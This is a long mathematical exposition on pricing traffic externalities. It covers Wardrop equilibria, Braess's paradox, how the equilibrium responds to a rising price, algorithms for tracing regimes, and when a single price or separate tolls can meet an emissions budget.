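| u to d | 1 |
| o to v | 1 |
| v to d | its load |
| u to v (the link) | 0 |

Without the link, half the traffic goes through u and half through v, and everyone's trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. When the link opens, the first driver to try the route from o to u to v to d needs only 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, so others follow. But everyone who takes this route uses both roads that slow down with traffic. At equilibrium all the traffic uses it, and the trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Going back to an old route would not help, because that would also take 2.

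The web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, hosted by Braess's university in Bochum, calls the effect counterintuitive rather than a real paradox, since an equilibrium need not be an optimum.

Now put a price on the link, with externality factor 1 there and 0 on the other roads. If a share z of the traffic uses the link, each of the two roads that can slow down carries (1 + z)/2. The route over the link therefore costs 1 + z + λ, and each of the other routes costs (1 + z)/2 + 1. These are equal when z = 1 − 2λ, so the link empties as the price goes from 0 to 1/2:

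| Price λ | Traffic on the link (= G) | T | Cost per traveller, with charge | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.625 | 1.75 | 1.0625 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The total travel time falls from 2 to 1.5, and so does each traveller's cost including the charge. At λ = 1/4, half the travellers pay the charge, yet everyone is better off than without it, even if the authority wastes the revenue. Φ rises throughout, as it must by the theorem.

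Travellers' costs depend on where the authority puts the charge. Cole and colleagues compare the charge on the link with a toll of 1/2 on each of the two roads that slow down with traffic. That toll also empties the link and shortens every trip to 3/2. But every traveller must use one of the tolled roads, so each one's total cost is 3/2 + 1/2 = 2, the same as with no toll, and travellers benefit only if they get the money back in some form.

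### When a charge can lower everyone's cost

Milchtaich defines Braess's paradox as a situation in which higher cost curves on some roads lead to lower costs at equilibrium. Raising the price is one way to raise cost curves. In his example, a trip takes 21 minutes, but only 20 if the link between the two routes deteriorates so badly that nobody uses it.

He shows that for travellers with the same costs, origin and destination, the shape of the network determines whether the paradox can occur. If the network contains the five-road pattern above, possibly with extra junctions and roads, some choice of cost functions produces the paradox. It can never occur in a series-parallel network, which is built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. In such a network, a higher price never lowers the travellers' cost including the charge.

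The selfish outcome can still be wasteful there. Milchtaich imagines visitors to a seaside town who choose between two beaches on Saturday and again on Sunday. On each day, the near beach costs a visitor 2x, where x is the share of visitors on it, and the far beach costs 2 plus the share there. Everybody goes to the near beach on both days, so each visitor's total cost is 4. If half went to the far beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each visitor's total cost would be 3.5.

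An entry fee of 1.5 at the near beach produces this even split on each day, but each visitor's weekend then costs 5, including fees. The fees average 1.5 per visitor, so visitors gain only if they get most of the money back. With the Braess link, they gain without any refund.

Cole and colleagues consider a network with one origin and one destination, where an authority sets a separate tax on each road. If every travel time is a straight-line function of load and the taxes are not refunded, the best taxes cannot reduce the travellers' cost, taxes included, by more than a factor of 4/3. The network above reaches this limit, since 2 divided by 3/2 is 4/3. The limit also holds for a common price, because it gives the authority less control than separate taxes.

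The gain can be much larger with other travel-time functions. In one network with eight junctions, removing three links cuts the travel time of every trip from 4 to 1, and a high enough charge on those links has the same effect. But finding the best taxes is hard. Cole and colleagues prove that even when travel times are linear in traffic, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within any factor smaller than 4/3 of the best possible, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

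The benefit also depends on how much traffic there is. In the network above, the free link slows everyone down only when demand is between 2/3 and 2. Below that range it is a useful shortcut, and above it nobody uses it. If demand is only 1/2 and there is no charge, everyone takes the free link and arrives after time 1. If the authority keeps the charge of 1/2, this route costs 1.5, as do the other two, so nobody gains by switching. The charge therefore raises everyone's cost from 1 to 1.5, although in heavy traffic it lowers that cost from 2 to 1.5.

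Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, prove a general version of this for networks with one origin and destination and travel times that are linear in traffic. Any set of routes that makes everyone worse off at one level of demand must make travellers better off at some lower level. They also note that detecting Braess's paradox in a network is computationally hard in general.

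T can fall and then rise in a single network for more complicated reasons than in the two-road example. Griesbach and colleagues construct a network in which low prices take traffic off a Braess link, so T falls. Above a price of 15, drivers start to choose a slow road with factor 0 over a fast parallel road with factor 1, and T rises again. The total externality keeps falling as the price rises. They also ran simulations on models of real road networks, and T behaved similarly in the model of Anaheim, California.

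### Harm that depends on the load

The proof relies on constant externality factors, but a car in a traffic jam often emits more per kilometre than one on an open road. Griesbach and colleagues show that if the factor depends on the load, the total externality can rise with the price.

Their example again has the shape of Braess's network, now with a demand of 2. The travel time is 1/4 on the link and 0 on every other road. Each traveller causes no harm on the link, harm equal to the load on the roads from o to u and from v to d, and always 5/2 on the other two roads.

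At a low price, one unit of traffic goes through u and one through v, and nobody uses the link. Each traveller causes 1 + 5/2 = 7/2 units of harm, so G = 7. A traveller who took the link would be charged for only 1 + 1 = 2 units, but the trip would take 1/4 longer. Once the price exceeds 1/6, the smaller charge is worth the extra time, and some travellers switch. From λ = 1/2 on, everyone takes the link. The two roads whose harm depends on load then each carry 2 units, so each traveller causes 4 units of harm and G = 8.

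In the table, Ψ is the externality's potential, the sum over all roads of the integral of each road's factor from zero to its load. Φ is the same sum with travel times in place of the factors.

| Price λ | Traffic on the link | G | Ψ | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 1/6 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 0.5 | 6.875 | 5.3125 | 0.125 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 7 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 or more | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

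G dips slightly before it rises. Raising the price from 1/10 to 1/2 makes travellers cause more harm and take longer.

Each driver has a sensible reason to switch to the link: they pay for the harm their own vehicle causes, and switching reduces it. But switching also adds to the load on two roads, which increases the harm caused by every other vehicle there, and the driver pays nothing for that increase. At a high price the charge dominates the choice of route, and the drivers are in effect playing Braess's game with harm in place of travel time.

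The monotonicity proof still works with Ψ in place of G. Equilibria at price λ now minimise Φ + λΨ, and the same two inequalities show that Ψ cannot rise when the price does. In the example, Ψ falls from 6 to 4. When the factors are constant, Ψ equals G, and the original result follows.

G also has to fall if every factor is a constant times the same power of the load. For instance, if the harm per traveller on each road is proportional to that road's load, G is twice Ψ, so the two fall together. The example avoids this because harm per traveller grows with the load on some roads and is constant on others.

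## How the equilibrium moves from one price to the next

With constant externality factors, a higher price never raises the total externality G, but this does not determine how quickly G falls. In the example with the town road and the bypass, each extra unit of price takes half a unit of traffic off the town road until that road is empty at λ = 3. Similarly, in any network with straight-line travel times, every load changes at a constant rate over a range of prices, and the rates change abruptly at certain prices.

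### Rates of change as electric currents

Suppose that edge e has travel time a_e x_e + b_e with slope a_e > 0, and that all travellers have the same origin and destination. Call an edge active if it lies on a cheapest path. Let p_v be the priced cost of the cheapest way from the origin to junction v. For an active edge from v to w,

p_w − p_v = a_e x_e + b_e + λ g_e.

Now raise the price so slightly that the same edges stay active, and write x_e' and p_v' for the changes per unit of price. Then

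p_w' − p_v' = a_e x_e' + g_e.

Demand is fixed, so traffic that leaves one road must move to another. At every junction, the total change in flow on the incoming edges equals the total change on the outgoing edges. Rates of change with this property form a circulation.

An electric circuit obeys the same equations. Each active edge corresponds to a wire with resistance a_e and a battery of voltage −g_e, and x_e' is the current. A steep travel-time function acts like a high resistance, because travel on the road slows after only a few drivers switch to it. If every route has the same total externality factor, the voltages cancel around every loop, no current flows and nobody changes route.

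To find the response of G, multiply the last equation by x_e' and add up over the active edges. On the left, each p_v' ends up multiplied by the change in inflow minus the change in outflow at v, which is zero. On the right, the sum of g_e x_e' is the rate of change of G. Therefore

dG/dλ = −Σ_e a_e (x_e')².

In the circuit, the sum is the power that the resistances turn into heat. In the two-road example, both slopes are 1 and the rates are −1/2 and 1/2, so dG/dλ = −(1/4 + 1/4) = −1/2, which agrees with G = (3 − λ)/2. In the Braess network with a charge on the link, the two roads with slope 1 each lose traffic at rate 1 and the other roads have slope 0, so dG/dλ = −2, which matches the link's load of 1 − 2λ.

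For two parallel roads that are both in use, the equations give

dG/dλ = −(g₁ − g₂)² / (a₁ + a₂).

Doubling the difference between the externality factors makes the response four times as strong, and halving both slopes makes it twice as strong. If the slopes are close to zero, a tiny change in price can make almost everyone switch routes.

The same cancellation gives the response of the potential. Its rate of change is the sum of t_e(x_e) x_e', and on active edges t_e(x_e) = p_w − p_v − λ g_e, so

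dΦ/dλ = −λ dG/dλ.

At price λ, avoiding a little more harm therefore raises the potential by λ per unit of harm avoided. In the two-road example, Φ = 3.75 + λ²/4, which rises at rate λ/2 as λ increases.

Total travel time has one more term:

dT/dλ = −λ dG/dλ + Σ_e a_e x_e x_e'.

The first term is the extra time that switching drivers accept to avoid the charge. The second is the change in the delay that drivers cause each other. At λ = 0 only the second term remains, so a small charge reduces T if, on balance, it moves traffic away from the roads where one more driver delays others most. In the two-road example, the town road contributes −0.75 to the second term and the bypass contributes 0.25, so T starts to fall at rate 1/2.

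With several commodities, the changes in each commodity's flow form a circulation on its own active edges, and summing these circulations gives the same formulas. If travel times are nonlinear in load, a_e is the slope at the current load, so the rates change as the price rises.

### What happens at a breakpoint

A regime is a range of prices over which the same edges are active. If the travel-time functions consist of several straight pieces, each load must also stay on the same piece. A breakpoint is a price at which one regime ends and another begins.

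Adding a country road with travel time 3 + x₃ and externality factor 0 to the two-road example shows both kinds of change in the active roads. Without a charge, the town road and the bypass each take 2.5, so nobody uses the country road. As the price rises, more drivers take the bypass, and at λ = 1 it takes 3, the same as the empty country road.

| Price λ | Active roads | Rate for town road | Rate for bypass | Rate for country road | dG/dλ |
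|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | town, bypass | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 1 to 2.5 | all three | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| above 2.5 | bypass, country | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a path comes into use, it first ties with the lowest-cost paths while it is still empty, and then gains traffic. When a path drops out of use, it loses its last traffic while it still ties with the lowest-cost paths, and then its cost exceeds theirs. Loads change continuously in both cases.

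The town road empties faster after λ = 1 because its drivers now spread over two alternatives, each of which slows down less. This is an instance of a general rule. Within a regime, the rates x_e' are the circulation z on the active edges that minimises

½ Σ_e a_e z_e² + Σ_e g_e z_e,

and the minimum is half of dG/dλ. If the set of cheapest paths expands at a breakpoint, there are more circulations to choose from, so the minimum cannot rise and G falls at least as fast as before. If the set shrinks, G falls at most as fast as before. Moving to a steeper piece of a travel-time function also weakens the response or leaves it the same. If some paths enter just as others leave, the response can change either way.

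In the earlier example with externality factors 0, 1 and 3, λ = 0.6 is a breakpoint. At that price, the middle road stops gaining traffic and starts losing it. The rate at which its traffic changes with λ goes from 1/3 to −1/2, and dG/dλ goes from −14/3 to −1/2.

At the breakpoint, it may not be obvious which of the tied paths will gain traffic. For growing demand, Klimm and Warode (2018) find these paths with a quadratic program in *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand*. In the program, edges that are active but empty can only gain traffic, and inactive edges stay empty. To handle a rising price instead, it is enough to keep demand fixed and add the term Σ g_e z_e to the objective.

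### How sensitive the loads are

If travel times are continuous and strictly increasing, the loads are continuous in the price. As a sequence of prices approaches λ, any limit of the corresponding loads must minimise Φ + λG, and only one list of loads does.

If every slope is at least some a > 0, there is also a limit on how far the loads can move. Take equilibrium loads x and y at two prices and add their variational inequalities, as in the second uniqueness proof. The charges no longer cancel, and what remains implies

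‖x − y‖ ≤ (‖g‖ / a) × (difference in price),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all edges. A bound of this form, proportional to the change in the input, is a Lipschitz bound. In the two-road example, it allows the loads to move by at most 1 when the price goes from 0 to 1, and they actually move by about 0.71.

The bound can fail if a slope is zero at even one load. Suppose two units of traffic choose between two identical roads with travel time 1 + (x − 1)³, and the authority charges λ for the first road. Without a charge, each road carries one unit, the load at which its travel-time curve is flat. The charge moves (λ/2)^(1/3) units to the second road, so a charge of 0.002 takes a tenth of the traffic off the first. At λ = 0, the first road's load falls at an infinite rate, but its travel time falls at a rate of 1/2.

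Earlier research found the same difference between costs and loads. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini report in *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) that Patriksson gave exact conditions in 2004 for equilibria to have directional derivatives, which are rates of change as the inputs move in a given direction. In 2007, Josefsson and Patriksson proved that equilibrium costs have such derivatives and observed that edge loads may not.

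Cominetti and colleagues prove that if demand changes smoothly, the loads do too, as long as the set of cheapest paths stays the same and all slopes are positive. They give an example in which a zero slope causes a kink even though the same paths stay in use. Two roads have identical travel times up to a load of 1, and both curves have zero slope at that point. Beyond it, one rises twice as steeply as the other. Additional drivers split evenly until total demand reaches 2, and from then on about 59% of them take the road that rises less steeply. The theorem does not cover the formula that planners use most, because its slope is zero on an empty road. Cominetti and colleagues leave open whether the result still holds when the slope is zero only at zero load.

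Wu and Möhring (2021), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PoA in non-atomic congestion games*, study how the price of anarchy depends on demands and road costs, which may include tolls. They define the price of anarchy for a given network as the ratio of the total cost in equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. If the demands or costs change by a small amount δ, this ratio changes by at most a constant times √δ when the slopes of the cost functions are bounded, and by at most a constant times δ when the slopes are all positive. Wu and Möhring conclude that tolls must be considerable to reduce the price of anarchy significantly. But the constant depends on the network, and they prove that no single constant works for all networks, so the bound does not show how large a toll has to be.

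The model in *Convex Duality in Perturbed Utility Route Choice* (Fosgerau and Sørensen, 2026) is a recent alternative to Wardrop's that gives smoother predictions. A traveller chooses a flow on each link, meaning the probability that a trip uses it. The traveller minimises the fixed costs of the links plus a strictly convex function of each flow. Travellers do not congest one another. Traffic spreads over several routes because the convex term penalises relying on a single route, rather than because roads slow down, as in Wardrop's model. Fosgerau and Sørensen prove that the best flow is unique, derive a formula for how it responds to link costs, and compare their model to an electric circuit.

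The mathematics is nearly the same despite the different interpretation. With one origin and destination, Φ + λG is also a linear term plus a strictly convex function of each load. If the convex term is half the squared flow, the traveller's problem is a Wardrop problem with one unit of demand and all slopes equal to 1, so the Lipschitz bound holds with a = 1. This version still has breakpoints because links can be empty. With an entropy term instead, every link carries some flow, so the set of paths in use never changes.

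### Tracing the whole curve

Griesbach and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the exact equilibrium at every price if travel-time functions are continuous, strictly increasing and piecewise linear. Such functions can approximate any continuous travel-time function as closely as desired.

The algorithm first finds the equilibrium at a single price. It divides each road's load into segments, one for each straight piece of the road's travel-time function, and minimises the potential over all ways to fill them. Travel time increases with load, so the earlier segments always fill first at the minimum. This makes the task a standard quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than some power of the input's size).

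The solution shows which edges are active for each commodity and which piece of its travel-time function each road is on. With these fixed, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the flows, the junction costs p_v and the price. A linear program can therefore find the lowest and highest prices at which the conditions still hold, along with an equilibrium at each. Any weighted average of these two equilibria is an equilibrium at the same weighted average of the two prices, so the two together give an equilibrium at every price in the regime.

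The algorithm starts with two prices, zero and a price so high that everyone uses only the paths with the lowest externality. If the externality factors are whole numbers, one more than the sum of all roads' travel times at full demand is high enough, because no time saving can then make up for the charge on one extra unit of externality. The algorithm finds the regimes at these two prices, then the regime at the price halfway across the gap between them, and repeats this in any gaps that remain.

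In the three-road example, the high price is 3 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 13. Solving at λ = 0 gives the regime from 0 to 1, and solving at λ = 13 gives the regime from 2.5 upwards. Solving at the midpoint of the gap, λ = 1.75, gives the regime from 1 to 2.5, so three equilibria are enough to describe the whole curve.

The procedure always finishes because each midpoint gives a new combination of active edges and pieces, and with m roads, k commodities and r pieces per road, there are at most 2^(km) × r^m combinations. In the three-road example this limit is 8, but only 3 combinations occur.

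Klimm and Warode instead trace equilibria in order as demand changes. Their method extends Katzenelson's algorithm for electrical networks. It computes the direction in which the equilibrium moves, follows it to the next breakpoint, and updates the direction there. In a network with n junctions, each update takes about n² operations, unless several edges reach a breakpoint at once. In that case, they use a tie-breaking rule that imitates a tiny disturbance of the equilibrium. The method never returns to a regime it has left.

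### Changing demand instead of the price

In the circuit for growing demand, one unit of current enters at the origin and leaves at the destination, and there are no batteries. With a single origin and destination, travel time rises at a rate equal to the effective resistance of the active network, which is the voltage needed to drive one unit of current through it. An extra active road can only lower this resistance, so, as Klimm and Warode point out, Braess's paradox does not affect the rate at which travel time grows within a regime.

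Hall proved in 1978 that more demand between one origin and destination never reduces the travel time between them. A higher price, by contrast, can reduce the sum of travellers' time and the charge, as it does in the Braess network.

Cominetti and colleagues also report that if travel times are polynomials of degree at most d, multiplying demand by 1 + ε multiplies equilibrium costs by at most (1 + ε)^d. The planners' formula has degree 4, so 1% more traffic raises travel times by at most about 4.1%. In some networks, however, an arbitrarily small increase in demand replaces every path in use, even though the edge loads hardly change.

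In 2016, O'Hare and colleagues observed in simulations that, as demand rises, total travel time starts to grow more slowly at breakpoints where the set of cheapest paths expands. They conjectured that this always happens. Cominetti and colleagues disprove the general conjecture with a network that Fisk studied in 1979, but they prove that total travel time cannot start to grow faster at such a breakpoint if all demands grow in proportion and all slopes are positive.

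In this network, roads lead from a to b, from b to c and directly from a to c. Travel time on each of the first two equals its load, and travel time on the direct road is 90 plus its load. One unit of traffic travels from a to b, 100 units travel from b to c, and the demand t from a to c grows. Up to t = 11, everyone going from a to c takes the direct road. Beyond that, a third of the additional travellers go through b.

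With the second route, the travel time from a to c grows by 2/3 per unit of demand instead of 1. But the route also sends traffic onto the road that the 100 units use, so total travel time grows by 142 per unit instead of 112. The rule for G under a rising price has no such exception, and it holds for any number of commodities.

### Why there can be exponentially many regimes

The tracing algorithm is fast if there are few regimes. But the number of regimes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, even with one origin and destination and travel times that increase linearly with traffic. Klimm and Warode show this for changes in demand by nesting Braess networks.

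In the original Braess network, everybody takes the route over the link up to a demand of 1, so the link's load rises with demand. Between 1 and 2, traffic uses all three routes and the link's load falls. Above 2, the link is empty.

Now replace the link of a larger Braess network with this entire small network, and let the two roads that always take time 1 in the original take time 10 in the larger network. As total demand grows, traffic through the small network rises and later falls back to zero. The small network therefore goes through all its regimes twice, once forwards and once backwards:

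| Total demand | Traffic through the small network | Routes in use inside it | Do some travellers avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | over the link | no |
| 1 to 2 | rises from 1 to 2 | all three | no |
| 2 to 6 | rises from 2 to 6 | the two without the link | no |
| 6 to 14 | falls from 6 to 2 | the two without the link | yes |
| 14 to 15 | falls from 2 to 1 | all three | yes |
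| 15 to 20 | falls from 1 to 0 | over the link | yes |
| above 20 | 0 | none | yes |

The traffic patterns on the way back differ from the earlier ones because some travellers now avoid the small network. The original Braess network has four sets of roads in use, counting the empty set, and the nested one has eight.

Each additional layer adds two junctions and four roads and doubles the number of patterns. A network with 30 layers has 62 junctions and 121 roads, but more than two billion patterns. The load on the innermost link rises and falls twice as often with each added layer. Giving the roads with constant travel times a very small slope preserves the construction and makes all travel times strictly increasing.

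Griesbach and colleagues turn this into a result about prices by adapting a construction from earlier work on the information that drivers receive. They add a direct road from the origin to the destination and charge only for that road. Total demand stays the same, but as the price rises, travellers move from the direct road to the nested network, which passes through its regimes one after another as its traffic grows. The total externality is the load on the direct road, so it never rises, even while loads inside the nested network repeatedly rise and fall.

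## Which targets a single price can meet, and how to find it

An authority that prices a harm usually starts with a target, such as a limit on a city's traffic emissions. It needs to know whether any price meets the target and, if so, the lowest one that does. Tracing the equilibrium through all prices would answer both questions, but the equilibrium can pass through exponentially many regimes, so more direct methods are useful.

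A flow is implementable if some price λ ≥ 0 makes it a Wardrop equilibrium. A budget B, an upper limit on the total externality G, is implementable if some price has an equilibrium with G ≤ B.

### A test for a single flow

Suppose the authority would like to see a particular flow u. Freeze every road's travel time at its value under u. At these frozen times, the total travel time of any feasible flow y is

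T_u(y) = Σ_e t_e(u_e) y_e.

Griesbach and colleagues prove that u is implementable exactly when no feasible flow y with G(y) ≤ G(u) has a lower T_u than u. If the externality factors depend on the loads, the test also fixes them at their values under u. Checking the condition means solving a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints.

One half of the proof is short. If u is an equilibrium at price λ, the variational inequality from the second uniqueness proof holds, so no rerouting lowers the total of time and charges at the frozen values:

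T_u(u) + λG(u) ≤ T_u(y) + λG(y).

When G(y) ≤ G(u), the charges under y are no higher than under u, so the time under y cannot be lower.

It remains to find a price for any u that passes the test. We can plot each feasible flow y as a point, with G(y) on the horizontal axis and T_u(y) on the vertical axis. Because both are linear in the path flows, the points fill a convex polygon. If u passes the test, every point lower than u's point is also further to the right. Therefore some straight line through u's point, level or sloping down to the right, has the whole polygon on or above it. The line never needs to be vertical because a polygon has straight sides. If its slope is −λ, the inequality above holds for every feasible y. This is the variational inequality, which only equilibria satisfy, so u is an equilibrium at price λ.

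Griesbach and colleagues find the same λ using linear programming duality. λ is the dual variable of the constraint G(y) ≤ G(u), so it measures how much the frozen travel time would fall if one more unit of harm were permitted. With several harms, each has its own constraint and price.

In the example with the town road and the bypass, the flow with one unit on each road has frozen times of 2 and 3. At those times, a flow with y₁ units in town has T_u = 2y₁ + 3(2 − y₁) = 6 − y₁. Among flows with y₁ ≤ 1, T_u is lowest at y₁ = 1, so the one-unit flow passes, and the slope of −1 gives λ = 1. The flow with 1.75 units in town fails. Its frozen times are 2.75 and 2.25, so T_u = 4.5 + 0.5y₁, and moving drivers to the bypass would reduce both time and harm. Only a subsidy of 0.5 for driving through town would produce this flow.

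### What separate tolls can do

With more than two roads, a common price can produce only a small subset of the possible flows. In the earlier example with externality factors 0, 1 and 3, three units of traffic choose among three roads whose travel times equal their loads. Suppose the authority wants to close the dirtiest road and split the traffic evenly between the other two. With travel times frozen at 1.5, 1.5 and 0, this flow has T_u = 4.5 and G = 1.5. Putting 2.5 units on the cleanest road and 0.5 on the dirtiest causes the same harm but has T_u = 3.75, so the desired flow fails the test. Any positive price would make the middle road cost more than the cleanest one, and a price of zero would not keep drivers off the dirtiest road. A toll of 1.5 on the dirtiest road alone would produce the desired flow.

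The same test covers separate tolls on each road if we count the traffic on each road as a separate harm. The test then compares u only with flows that put no more traffic on any road than u does. The flow u is minimal if every such flow has the same load as u on every road. A minimal flow passes the test whatever the travel times are.

This is harder when drivers value time differently, because they react differently to the same toll. *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) proves that a single toll on each road, the same for every driver, can still produce the flow with the least total travel time if all drivers have the same origin and destination. In Pigou's example, the best flow puts half the traffic on the road whose travel time equals its load. Suppose half the drivers count each unit of toll as one unit of travel time, and the other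 half count it as two. Any toll between 1/4 and 1/2 on that road keeps the first group on it and moves the second group to the other road.

Their proof starts from a rule for correcting a bad set of tolls. In an earlier draft, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2002), the rule adds to each toll the ratio of the road's actual load to its target load, minus 1, but keeps the toll between zero and some large maximum. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of tolls stays the same under this rule, and the network's structure then implies that these tolls produce the target. This proves that the tolls exist but gives no way to compute them. For a finite number of driver types and convex travel-time functions, Cole and colleagues also describe all suitable tolls by a small set of linear inequalities. An authority can use these to choose, for instance, the tolls that collect the least money.

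The theorem requires every driver to care at least a little about money. If 60% of the drivers in Pigou's example ignored tolls, the congestible road would carry at least 0.6 units whatever the toll, so no toll could reduce its traffic to 1/2. Tolls may also have to be very high, even when all drivers weigh time against money in the same way.

Two papers extend the result to several origins and destinations: *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, 2004) and *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games* (Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, 2004). Fleischer and colleagues show that tolls can enforce *any* minimal list of loads, not only the one with the least travel time, and replace the fixed-point argument with linear programming duality.

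The linear program keeps the frozen travel times but converts each type's time into money by dividing it by that type's weight w_i. It assigns types to routes to minimize the total value of the time spent, with no road carrying more than its target load. The dual variable of each road's constraint becomes that road's toll. At the optimum, every type uses only routes with the lowest sum of converted time and tolls, so nobody wants to switch. Because the target is minimal, the loads equal it exactly. Fleischer and colleagues bound the necessary tolls by a number that does not depend on how many users or commodities there are but grows exponentially with the size of the network.

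*Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (Harks, 2019) applies the same duality to any setting in which players' costs depend on the total use of shared resources. In this framework, road tolls are closely related mathematically to market-clearing prices and to the signals that control congestion in communication networks.

The case where only certain roads can be tolled lies between charging one common price and choosing a toll freely for every road. According to *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017), Hoefer and colleagues proved in 2008 that it is NP-hard to find the tolls on a given set of roads that minimise total travel time. They also found an efficient algorithm for parallel roads where travel time is a straight-line function of traffic.

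### Why every feasible budget has a price

A common price cannot produce most flows, but an authority with an emissions target only needs some equilibrium within its budget, not a particular flow. If the externality factors are constant, such an equilibrium exists for every feasible budget, meaning one that at least one flow meets.

To prove this in the standard model, let u be the flow with the lowest Beckmann potential Φ among all flows with G ≤ B. Take any flow y with G(y) ≤ G(u) and shift a small share ε of the traffic from u to y. The mixture still meets the budget, so Φ cannot have fallen. Since Φ changes by about ε(T_u(y) − T_u(u)), T_u(y) is at least T_u(u). So u passes the test, and some price implements it. When travel times strictly increase with load, G is unique at that price, so every equilibrium there meets the budget.

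Griesbach and colleagues prove the result for much more general travel times, where a queue on one road can slow traffic on another and a potential need not exist. For each flow u within the budget, they consider the flows within the budget that minimise T_u. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some u is itself among the minimisers of T_u, and that flow passes the test.

With fixed demand, the lowest feasible budget can be far above zero. In the earlier example with the long bypass, no price can bring emissions below 2.

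Above a certain price, everyone takes only least-externality paths. Griesbach and colleagues also give a closer estimate of this price than the one the tracing algorithm uses. For each commodity, they subtract the shortest time that any of its paths could need from the longest, then divide by the difference between the lowest and second-lowest externality of its paths. The largest result over all commodities is a high enough price. In the two-road example, the longest time is 4, on a full bypass, and the shortest is 1, on an empty town road. The externalities differ by 1, so the formula gives (4 − 1)/1 = 3, exactly the price at which the town road empties. The formula can also give a higher price than necessary. In the long bypass example, it again gives 3, although all traffic is already on the cleaner road at λ = 1.

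When several harms each have a budget, suitable prices still exist, but they may not guarantee that traffic meets the budgets. Griesbach and colleagues give an example with two roads that take no time to travel and each cause a single, different kind of harm. One unit of traffic has to travel, and the budget allows half a unit of each harm. Both roads stay in use only if the two prices are equal, and then every split of the traffic is an equilibrium, including splits that break one of the budgets. Travel times that strictly increase with traffic remove this difficulty too, because they make the equilibrium loads unique.

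### Budgets when the harm depends on the load

If the harm per traveller changes with the load, some feasible budgets have no price that implements them. In an example from Griesbach and colleagues, one unit of traffic chooses between two roads with fixed travel times of 0 and 1, and each traveller causes harm equal to the load on their road. The total harm G is x₁² + x₂², which is 1/2 at an even split and higher otherwise. At an even split, both roads have the same charge, so everybody prefers the faster one, and no price implements the budget of 1/2.

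The failure in this case is slight. For λ ≥ 1, G equals 1/2 + 1/(2λ²), so a price of 10 meets a budget of 0.505. Griesbach and colleagues prove that if every factor is a constant times the same power of the load, some price meets any budget above the minimum.

In other networks, the authority has to relax its target much more. If the harm per traveller on each of Pigou's two roads equals that road's travel time, a price of λ multiplies every cost by 1 + λ, which changes nobody's choice. Everyone stays on the congestible road and G is 1 at every price, while an even split would lower it to 3/4. An authority with a budget just above 3/4 must raise that budget by a factor of almost 4/3 before any price can meet it.

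For factors of the form ax + b, where x is the load and a and b are not negative, 4/3 is also the most that an authority ever needs. The proof rests on an inequality for any two loads x and y:

(ax + b)y ≤ (ay + b)y + ¼(ax + b)x.

It holds because a(xy − y²) is never more than ax²/4. Now let y be a flow with G(y) < B, and let x be an equilibrium at price λ. The variational inequality gives

λ Σ_e g_e(x_e)(x_e − y_e) ≤ Σ_e t_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e) ≤ D,

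where D is the largest value that the middle sum takes for any feasible x. Adding up the inequality for loads over all roads shows that Σ_e g_e(x_e) y_e is at most G(y) + ¼G(x). Together these yield

¾G(x) ≤ G(y) + D/λ.

At any positive price of at least D/(B − G(y)), the right side is at most B, so G(x) is at most 4B/3. This bound holds for every equilibrium at that price.

The price of anarchy for straight-line travel times is also 4/3, which follows from the same inequality with travel time in place of harm. At a very high price, drivers choose routes by harm instead of travel time, so total harm can exceed its optimum by the same ratio as total travel time can in ordinary selfish routing. For factors that are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, Griesbach and colleagues show that the limit is 1/(1 − β), with β = d/(d + 1)^((d+1)/d). For degree 4, the budget may have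 to be about 2.15 times as large.

For several load-dependent harms, they prove that prices within this limit exist. However, their method for computing prices through convex optimisation needs the larger factor d + 1, which is 5 for degree 4. They leave open whether convex optimisation can also find prices within the smaller limit.

### Finding the lowest sufficient price

With constant factors, G never rises with the price, so an authority can search for the lowest sufficient price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. At each step, it solves for the equilibrium at the middle price. If G is within the budget, the lowest sufficient price is no higher than the middle price, and otherwise it is higher. The top of the initial range can be any price above the threshold at which only least-externality paths remain in use.

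Plain halving only approximates the answer, but for piecewise linear travel times, the version by Griesbach and colleagues finds it exactly. After computing each equilibrium, the algorithm finds the whole regime around the current price, as the tracing algorithm does. If G crosses the budget within that regime, solving one linear equation gives the price. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the regime and all prices on the wrong side of it.

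In the example with the town road, the bypass and the country road, the search for a price that meets a budget of 0.5 starts with the range of prices from 0 to 13. At the midpoint, 6.5, the town road is empty, and this regime extends down to 2.5, so the answer is at most 2.5. The next midpoint, 1.25, lies in the regime from 1 to 2.5, where G falls from 1 to 0 at a rate of 2/3 and reaches 0.5 at λ = 1.75.

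The number of steps stays manageable even if there are billions of regimes, because halving a range a few dozen times shrinks it by a factor of billions. The search could still take too many steps if some regimes were extremely narrow, but Griesbach and colleagues give a lower bound on their width. The end of a regime solves a system of linear equations with whole-number coefficients (after rescaling), so it is a fraction with a bounded denominator, and two different fractions with bounded denominators cannot be arbitrarily close. If the system has η variables and no coefficient exceeds μ, every regime of positive width is at least 1/(ημ)^(2η) wide. The number of halvings needed to reach this width grows only like η times the logarithm of ημ, so the whole search runs in polynomial time.

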